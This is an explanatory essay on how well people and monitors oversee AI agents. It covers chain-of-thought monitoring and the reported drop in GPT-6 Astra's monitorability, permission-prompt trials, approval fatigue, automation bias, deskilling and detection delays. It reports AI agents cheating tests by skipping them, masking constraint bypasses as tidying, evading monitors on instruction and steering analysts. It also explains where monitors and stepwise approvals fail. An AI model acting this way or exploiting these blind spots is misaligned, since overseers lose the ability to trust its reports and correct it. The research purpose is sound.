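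There is fairly strong evidence that monitors can detect misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues report that, in a study by Emmons and colleagues, monitors did perfectly or nearly so when the model needed its chain of thought. Other researchers found in 2025 that monitors reliably caught advanced models cheating on coding tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. In OpenAI's own tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions. The company has also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

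Bürger and colleagues tested the reply by measuring how often a fact influences an answer that the model could not have reached without reasoning. Their main example is medical diagnosis. They removed one sentence from a patient's description, such as the one giving the patient's sex, and had the model diagnose the patient at least a thousand times with the sentence and a thousand times without. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the sentence and p₀ the share without it. Then at least

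(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses depended on the sentence. If the model is right 50% of the time with it and 40% without, it owes at least a fifth of its correct answers to that sentence. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis with no chain of thought. Another AI model then judged whether each chain of thought actually used the fact as a reason. Merely repeating it did not count.

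On a task with ten possible thyroid conditions, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. Either factor almost never appeared in the model's reasoning as grounds for the diagnosis.

The researchers tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only when it chose an answer, after working through the laboratory values in writing. They took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have come earlier, by nudging the reasoning.

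A model may need to reason in writing to do a task without needing to write down the particular thing an overseer is looking for. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can be monitored for that thing when the thing itself takes enough dedicated thinking. They have not shown this, but it would explain Emmons and colleagues' good results. If so, a monitor has a decent chance of seeing an agent work out a complicated plan, and much less chance of seeing a bias that tilts many small decisions. The experiments used harmless tasks and models far smaller than the leading ones, and they show how often a fact mattered but not which individual answers it changed.

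### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it wrote there.

In OpenAI's standard tests, Astra does a task and a second model answers a question about what it did. The question may be whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps Astra took, or whether it cheated. OpenAI varies what the second model can see. When the second model saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. When it saw only the actions, it did better on Astra than on Sol. When it saw everything, it generally did worse on Astra. This last result matters most in practice because OpenAI uses the full view to monitor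 Astra in actual use.

Part of the improvement on actions is real. In two tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored better only because it concealed a violation less skillfully than Sol did.

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, more of which are empty or nearly so. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of the same length. In practice, though, an overseer has to work with whatever length the model writes. At the medium effort setting, where Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

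Even long reasoning can fail to show what influenced an answer. In a test where a patient's opinion accompanied a health question, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Bürger and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models. In a coding test, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

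Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer the model with reasoning switched off, but the improvement still weakens the argument from necessity, because overseers can no longer rely on the written reasoning for tasks that a model learns to do without it.

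OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. This caveat applies to the results on evasion but not to the decline in the standard tests, where Astra had no such instruction. OpenAI also notes that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol does, which is important because monitors have less to catch when a model misbehaves less.

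It is unclear why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on the chain of thought by grading it directly during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which run data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

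OpenAI researchers had foreseen this risk. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, several of them co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. OpenAI now expects that if future models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be inadequate in about a year. That forecast is based on one generation of models, and the trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training made chains of thought more informative about what a model would do, even in models whose reasoning had become compressed or evasive. The researchers used test models built to have these faults, so it is not yet known whether the training works on stronger agents that develop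 them on their own.

### When acceptable steps add up to harm

Even a complete and honest record can mislead an overseer who judges it one step at a time. Suppose the shop gives its agent the job of cutting storage costs. The shop backs up its customer database every night and keeps each backup for 90 days. Scattered among a few dozen routine requests, the agent asks the programmer to approve three changes:

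1. Keep each backup for 7 days. Nobody has needed an older one in years.
2. Take backups on Sunday nights only. The data change little during the week.
3. Delete customers who have not placed an order for two years.

The programmer approves the deletion partly because she can restore a backup if something goes wrong. Something does. The shop's wholesale customers pay by annual contract and never place orders on the website, so the agent deletes them too, on a Sunday afternoon. How long she has to notice depends on the backup settings:

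| Backup settings | Time left to restore the records |
|---|---|
| Nightly, kept for 90 days | about 89 days |
| Nightly, kept for 7 days | about 6 days |
| Weekly, kept for 90 days | about 83 days |
| Weekly, kept for 7 days | a few hours |

With both changes in place, the shop keeps only one backup at a time, and on Sunday night it is replaced by one that leaves out the wholesale customers. When a wholesaler phones on Monday, the shop has no backup from which to restore the wholesale customers.

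Either change to the backups alone would have left her at least several days to recover deleted data. Each request was reasonable for the system as she remembered it, but the system had changed by the time she approved the deletion. The log will show that she approved all three steps, but she was never asked to approve their combined effect, which was that the shop could permanently lose its customer records in an afternoon.

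An overseer answering a permission prompt judges one action at a time, but the outcome depends on the whole sequence, including how the actions affect one another. Approving each step is the same as approving the outcome only if each step's harm is independent of the others and the total stays small. The total can grow large even when every step is the same. Suppose a manager lets an agent cut prices by up to 5% at a time, and it cuts the price of a £100 item by 3% on 12 occasions. Each cut is well within the limit, but the price falls to about £69 (100 × 0.97¹²). If the item costs the shop £70, the shop now loses money on every sale.

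A cap on the total price change since the start of the month would catch the price cuts, because it is obvious what to add up. The backup example is harder because overseers would have to think of measuring how long the shop could still recover a deleted record. Reviewing the agent's plan would help if all three changes appeared in it, but agents often revise their plans as they work.

OpenAI faces a similar problem with the people who use its models. In its tests on self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals harmful intent, though the conversation as a whole can. The company has responded with a safeguard that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations.

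### More than anyone can read

An overseer who wants to judge the whole sequence has to read it or have something read it for her. Magentic-One's log for one trivia question ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If an agent makes a tool call every 20 seconds, and each call and its result total 100 words, an hour's work produces 18,000 words, which take 75 minutes to read. At that rate, an OpenAI researcher whose agents work 45 hours a day would have about 56 hours of reading to do every day, without allowing for fatigue.

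Reading a sample of the log is a sensible way to find recurring errors, but it is very likely to miss harm that depends on a combination of actions. If the programmer reads a random 5% of the log, she has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing any particular action, but only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing all three of the changes that lost the wholesale customers.

The record is also hard to use. Passi and Singh found that the relevant information is scattered across plans, action logs, tool calls and the agent's memory. Even with all of it available, users often cannot tell why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy midway. A running list of tool calls does little to help them notice that the agent is building on an earlier false result.

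Reviewers rely on summaries, or on other AI models that read an agent's record for them. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or alert a person. It warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may swamp people with alerts or miss critical failures. OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

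AI models can misjudge another model's reasoning even when they have the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to rate DeepSeek-14B's analyses of code from their security tasks as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and final answer, and the correct answer. Its verdict matched the human one in 42% of cases, compared with the 53% it would have matched by calling every analysis correct.

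The jury was much too lenient, calling only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses incorrect across the three models whose work it judged. In one case, it unanimously accepted an explanation of a security flaw that rested on a mistake about how the programming language marks the end of a piece of text. When the researchers required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it accepted almost nothing. Two human reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests the task was feasible, but the jury barely agreed with either. The jurors were older models, the best of them GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better.

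OpenAI's monitors also sometimes misread chains of thought. On a couple of long ones, a monitor lost track of whether the user had given approval before or after the model ran some code, or of which action the approval covered. Monitoring also helps only when the monitor is running.

### Choosing what to look at

The team at the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied gives agents repeatable tasks and examines the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching the agents as they work. One task is to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air.

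The agent starts with the position of each of a fly's legs in every frame of a video. It has to convert the positions into speeds, smooth them, and label each leg as planted when its speed is below 20 and moving when it is above 20. Without smoothing, the speeds are so jagged that the labels would keep switching. Finally, the agent has to discard the stretches when the fly is grooming or standing still, using a separate file that must line up with the speeds frame by frame.

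The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks this work by looking at graphs. A trained classifier could take account of the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames, and Ryo accepts that it would also be valid. But the cutoff is a line across a graph, so he can see at a glance which moments fall on either side. An overseer can sometimes see an agent's work more clearly by asking for a method that is easy to inspect.

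Passi and Singh generalise from this to what they call actionable, rather than exhaustive, transparency. They want companies that build agents to pick out the few signs that would reveal a serious problem in time to act. An expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed logs, while a novice may be better off with alerts and simple summaries. They also suggest letting users click on any part of an output to see the steps behind it. Users who clicked would have found the shortcut with the single fly more easily.

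This approach works only if somebody knows which signs to look for. Ryo's graph of the left and right legs, for example, would not reveal labels shifted by one frame. Comparing a few labels with the video at the moments when a foot touches down could expose the shift, because the agent's analysis does not change the original footage.

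## How well people review, and why they miss dangerous actions

Permission prompts avoid most of the problems of long logs and unreliable reasoning text, because the reviewer judges only one action at a time. We would expect people to review an agent's work best when they answer these prompts.

### The 2026 trial of permission prompts

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because the swap changed only what the tester saw. Anthropic also tested the automated monitor behind auto mode on the same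 commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). With a sample this large, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused 6 that the monitor allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
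|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human check alone stops 143 commands, and the monitor alone stops 937 (89.0%). Together they stop 943 (89.6%), six more than the monitor alone.

A second check helps most when it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked, but only about 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Gaube and colleagues call oversight "synergy" when a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The testers and the monitor meet that definition, but together they stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands than the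 monitor did alone.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may have occurred because people who approve everything without reading reach 50 prompts quickly, while careful readers may finish the session with fewer. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of tiredness from a change in who was answering.

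The article also leaves out how many harmless commands the testers and the monitor refused. This matters because a monitor that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Anthropic's monitor clearly doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a block. As a rough comparison for the testers, Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. Testers who refused 17% of dangerous commands were therefore telling them apart from routine ones to some extent, but once they refused only 5%, they were treating dangerous commands almost like any others.

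### Which decisions people examine

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These rates alone don't show that users read plans but approve prompts without reading them, because a perfect reviewer would produce the same rates if 3% of single actions and 39% of plans deserved refusal. The trial rules out this explanation for single actions. It remains possible for plans, because Anthropic did not test how many users would find a dangerous step hidden in one.

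Most refusals probably have little to do with danger. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, and a user refuses 3% of prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, she refuses 300. If she catches harmful actions at the testers' rate, only one or two of those refusals prevent harm. The rest reflect preferences, such as wanting a different file name or wanting to run the command herself. She may likewise reject a plan because she prefers another library, which usefully steers the agent but is little evidence of whether she would notice a missing backup.

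There are still good reasons to expect people to examine plans more closely than permission prompts. The user sees a plan just after describing what she wants, and she can compare its sentences with her own. Rejecting it wastes little work because the agent has not built anything yet. A permission prompt interrupts her while she is doing something else. She has to judge a command whose effect may depend on files she has never opened, and she may have to answer hundreds of prompts in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts. If the two figures are comparable, the refusal rate more than halved in five months, though either better agents or tired users could explain the drop.

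Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer approval prompts. Of the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

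People have sensible rules for deciding which requests to check closely. In the survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of a routine session should trigger at least one of these rules. Anthropic's testers were different people, but if they had followed similar rules, they would have refused far more than 13.6% of such commands. The most likely explanation is that a rule about dangerous requests only helps people who have already noticed the danger.

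### Objections to the trial

The code did not belong to the testers, and they would have lost nothing by wrecking a test environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may therefore have understood the dangerous command and approved it because the environment was disposable, which is hardly a failure of review. This probably accounts for some of the 910 approvals. It explains the fall from 17% to 5% less well, because the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end.

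Anthropic also has some evidence from people whose own work was at stake. It took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual approval did not prevent these harmful actions, even though the users had good reason to be careful. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the sample contains only flagged sessions.

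Paying people to be right may not help much either. *Studio Anthropic*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants. Participants answered hard questions after seeing AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong, and could always say that they did not know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of that of people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. The task was quite different from reading a command, since participants often had no way to check the suggestions, but the findings are some evidence that a lack of incentives does not explain the trial's result.

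The artificial setting could have helped or hindered the testers. A swapped-in command was unrelated to the work around it, which should have made it easier to spot than a real agent's mistake. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. But someone who saw a bizarre command in a paid study might have taken it for a glitch.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the trial's result. It sells the monitor, and it reported the trial in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, next to a claim that the feature makes customers more productive. The company also chose what to report and judged which commands were clearly dangerous. On a similar question, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and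 0 is what chance would give). The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's article, fully accepted that asking people to confirm every step doesn't keep them safe, but he pointed out that the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

### What independent tests found

No outside team seems to have repeated the trial's design, in which participants see one dangerous prompt and don't know what to look for. The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. Seven of the day's 18 actions went beyond the agent's permissions. People who had to answer a prompt for every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw and refused the rest, about 60%.

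A browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock gives a similar figure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 of these decisions and found that players caught about two thirds of the threats on average. They missed 11.7% of blatantly destructive commands, but 35% of commands that tried to access things outside the task, such as stored passwords. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some did so by blocking almost everything. Only about 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

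Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people review finished code instead of single actions. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the supplied checks. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%.

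All three results are much better than 13.6%, but they come from settings where problems were common. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to expect some. Wauters warns that threats are rare in daily work. The studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything about rarity, but older experiments that deliberately varied rarity also suggest that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

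### Attention over a long watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on submarine patrols missed faint signals late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer on a blank dial for two hours. It moved one step every second, but 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps at once, and the volunteers had to press a key when they saw this happen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he reported that they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse after that. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

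Mackworth could also prevent this decline. Volunteers kept up their early performance if they took a half-hour break between half-hour watches, or if he told them each time whether they had caught or missed a signal. Users of coding agents rarely get such feedback. A user who approves a harmful command may find out days later or not at all, and until then the result looks the same as that of a harmless one.

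The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and went from fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second, though some of that improvement surely came from practice. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

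Boredom is unlikely to fully explain the decline among Anthropic's testers, because they were busy, whereas Mackworth's volunteers only watched. Repetition probably matters as well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. This can happen even to someone who is well rested. A user who has clicked "yes" on the same dialog box 50 times may click it again before reading it.

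### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity directly in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for a knife in a bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did, although the tools were equally visible in every condition.

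Later work by Wolfe's group suggests that people miss rare targets because they come to expect nothing, so they need more evidence before reporting a target and give up searching sooner, not because they lose the ability to see one. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses were accidental responses. When they let volunteers take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that it persisted with harder pictures. Both explanations fit permission prompts, where users are accustomed to saying yes and often cannot take it back.

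It is also fairly reasonable to stop reading prompts carefully. If reading one properly takes 15 seconds and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a user has to read for more than eight hours, on average, to find a dangerous one. If the likely damage would take her less than a working day to repair, careful reading is a bad use of her time. Several of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described making this trade-off, checking important work and approving the rest without careful review. The reasoning fails when the rare mistake is a deleted customer database, because the damage then far outweighs the time saved.

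Going by Wolfe's figures, making an agent safer seems to reduce the harm that gets past an overseer, even if she becomes less alert as harm becomes rarer. If 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions are harmful and she misses 16% of them, 16 get through. If only 10 are harmful and she misses 30%, three get through. It would be dangerous, though, to count on her still catching 84% after the agent has improved.

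Asking people about fewer actions may therefore be safer than asking about all of them, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues. The trial's figures give a rough idea of when this is true. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a session, with a few dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A user who catches 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that will catch 8% overall. If she saw only the 50 requests most likely to be dangerous, and still caught 17% of the dangerous ones among them, she would catch more overall as long as those 50 included more than about 47% of all the dangerous requests. Her catch rate might also rise, because dangerous requests would be less rare among those she saw.

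According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argued in a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity and Anthropic told the same consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness of permission prompts. All three companies benefit when agents stop less often, but the experiments on attention support them on this point.

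Airports make targets less rare by sometimes projecting a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener whether she caught it, which provides the feedback that Mackworth found so useful. Anthropic's swapped prompts show that this is technically possible for coding agents too.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

People also watch a machine less closely when it has been reliable. Researchers call this automation complacency when people stop monitoring the system properly, and automation bias when they rely on its advice instead of checking for themselves.

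In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a usually reliable computer aid that pointed out problems. Six times, it missed a problem that the gauges plainly showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to only 59%. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid. Professional pilots seem to make similar errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55% of such cases, although the information they needed was in front of them.

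*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. In one of the central experiments, volunteers missed many failures of an automatic engine monitor while they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, but caught most of them when watching the monitor was their only job. The review found the same problems in experts and novices, and neither simple practice nor instructions to be careful removed them. This is discouraging for permission prompts, because agents are meant to free their users to do other things.

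Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes a more recent experiment in which three researchers at Anthropic asked 50 experienced analysts to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of Claude Code, an AI agent. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had instructed each agent, without telling the analysts, to argue for one option, picked at random, but not to misrepresent the data. The analysts went along with the agent in 86% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it and 6% of the time when the agent agreed.

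As TecnoAndroid points out, both options were defensible, so following a good argument was not a mistake. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also weaker, and was not statistically significant in the main analysis. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that people will catch at the planning stage what they miss in permission prompts, because they may be judging the plan with arguments that came from the agent. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and only 15% said where the arguments had come from.

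People also fail to notice that they are reviewing badly. In the study of silent defects, programmers who missed a defect rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases. Their confidence was about the same when they had fixed one, so a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Time was a better guide, since programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though finding a defect also gives someone more to do.

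### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even an attentive overseer has to understand what she is looking at. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines this knowledge in operators of industrial plants such as chemical works. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Mackworth had already shown that people are bad at watching for rare events. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because the system fails mostly in unusual conditions, and the operator has lost practice while the machine did the work.

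Her argument implies that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. The first generation of supervisors can rely on skills they gained by doing the work themselves, but the next generation will not have had that experience.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that training cannot solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person cannot check those decisions by making them herself, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That description seems slightly too strong for AI agents, because some results are much easier to check than to produce. A programmer who could not have found the bug in the billing software can still check whether next year's invoices are correct.

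### Measurements of skill loss

Many people who work with AI say they feel their skills slipping. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about how AI had changed their work. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that some worried about losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code. Such statements don't measure how much ability people have lost.

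Some of the best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the difference. But the doctors were very experienced, and the gap appeared within months.

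Experiments suggest that people who are still learning a skill learn less when an AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues with a similar result, in which coding agents helped students complete the first task but left them understanding the code less well.

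None of these studies followed overseers of AI agents over several years, so nobody knows how quickly good programmers become poor reviewers. There may also be gains, since some people use agents to try work they would otherwise never have learned about.

### Judging work one could not do

The study of silent defects suggests that skill in the underlying work matters a lot. Beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so it does not seem to substitute for practice in programming.

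Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a data-science task that many of them could not have done alone. They had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent would use the data to invent a stand-in for leaving, then predict that stand-in from the same data.

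Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 handed in a circular one, which predicted a label from the same data used to define it. For example, if the agent labels everyone who works more than 60 hours a week as likely to leave, and then uses weekly hours to predict that label, its predictions will be almost perfect but won't show who actually leaves. Two experts realised their model was circular, but no novices did. On questions about how their own model worked, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%.

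Expertise didn't help participants who didn't use it to check the work, and three of the eight experts scored zero on those questions. One of them had handed the whole job to several agents, chose not to look at the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before he could review the result. The participants who understood their work best completed only about 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the others. These figures are rough, since the study had only 20 participants and gave them half an hour, but they suggest a familiar problem, which is that understanding an agent's work takes up much of the time that delegating it was supposed to save.

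Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in the work they submitted, but Ma and colleagues found no evidence that their work was better.

Whether people can judge work they could not do themselves therefore depends on where a mistake would show. A customer can spot a wrong invoice because the mistake shows in the outcome. But when a mistake is in the method and makes the outcome look better, as in the circular model, only someone who knows the method and checks it has much chance of finding the mistake. Anyone can recognise some dangerous commands, but it takes some knowledge of the system to see that a routine-looking command will publish a password.

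*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep overseers competent. Companies could have them regularly do the underlying work without AI, rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks, and assign reviews only to people with the relevant expertise. They could also separate the reviewer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the work is approved. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, and airline pilots still practise flying without the autopilot. These measures are plausible but expensive, because companies would have to pay people to do work that their agents do faster. They also preserve only skills that people already have, so they help little with work that no available reviewer has ever been able to do.

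## The delay between an agent's action and its detection

If a reviewer mistakenly approves a dangerous action, someone may still discover the mistake later. The harm then depends largely on latency, the time from the agent's action until a correction takes effect.

Suppose the agent that maintains the shop's billing software starts sending wrong invoices at 9:00. The first complaint reaches the programmer at 10:30. By 11:15 she has worked out that the agent is the cause. She and her manager agree to stop it at 11:50, and its access ends at 12:00. Noticing the problem took 90 minutes, finding the cause took 45, deciding to stop the agent took 35, and ending its access took 10.

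Detecting a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do can each fail while the others work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A faster alarm would not have helped either company, because Hugging Face failed to understand the signs it had detected, and OpenAI's trouble came partly from its decision about how to respond. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several of the platform's security systems picked up signs of the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority while it was going on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert about suspicious agent activity reached OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, and they concluded that they did not need to stop the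 evaluation.

### How much harm a delay allows

The simplest estimate of the harm done before a correction is

H = r × h × τ

where r is the number of harmful actions per hour, h is the harm each one does and τ is the total delay in hours. If the agent sends 40 wrong invoices an hour and each costs £5 to put right, a delay of three hours costs 40 × £5 × 3 = £600. Half the delay would cost half as much. It makes no difference which part of the delay gets shorter, so a stop button that worked instantly would save this shop only 10 minutes out of 180.

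Harm often compounds, for example when the agent treats its own wrong invoices as correct and sends reminders and late fees based on them. If the hourly damage starts at r × h and grows at a rate g, the total is

H = (r × h / g) × (e^(gτ) − 1)

Suppose the hourly damage starts at £200 and doubles every hour. After three hours the total is about £2,020, and more than half of it comes from the last hour. Stopping the agent after an hour and a half would have kept it to about £530, so halving the delay now prevents almost three quarters of the harm. (The stability limit in control theory answers a different question, which is whether late corrections can bring a growing error under control at all.)

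Neither formula applies to a single act, such as deleting the customer database. Stopping the agent prevents all of the harm if the stop takes effect even a second before the deletion, and none after that. Once the data is deleted, further delay matters only if there is a deadline for repairing the damage, such as the day the shop's last good backup expires. For acts like this, the overseer needs to compare her delay with the time left before the act or the deadline, and the number of actions per hour is of little use.

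### What half an hour meant at Hugging Face

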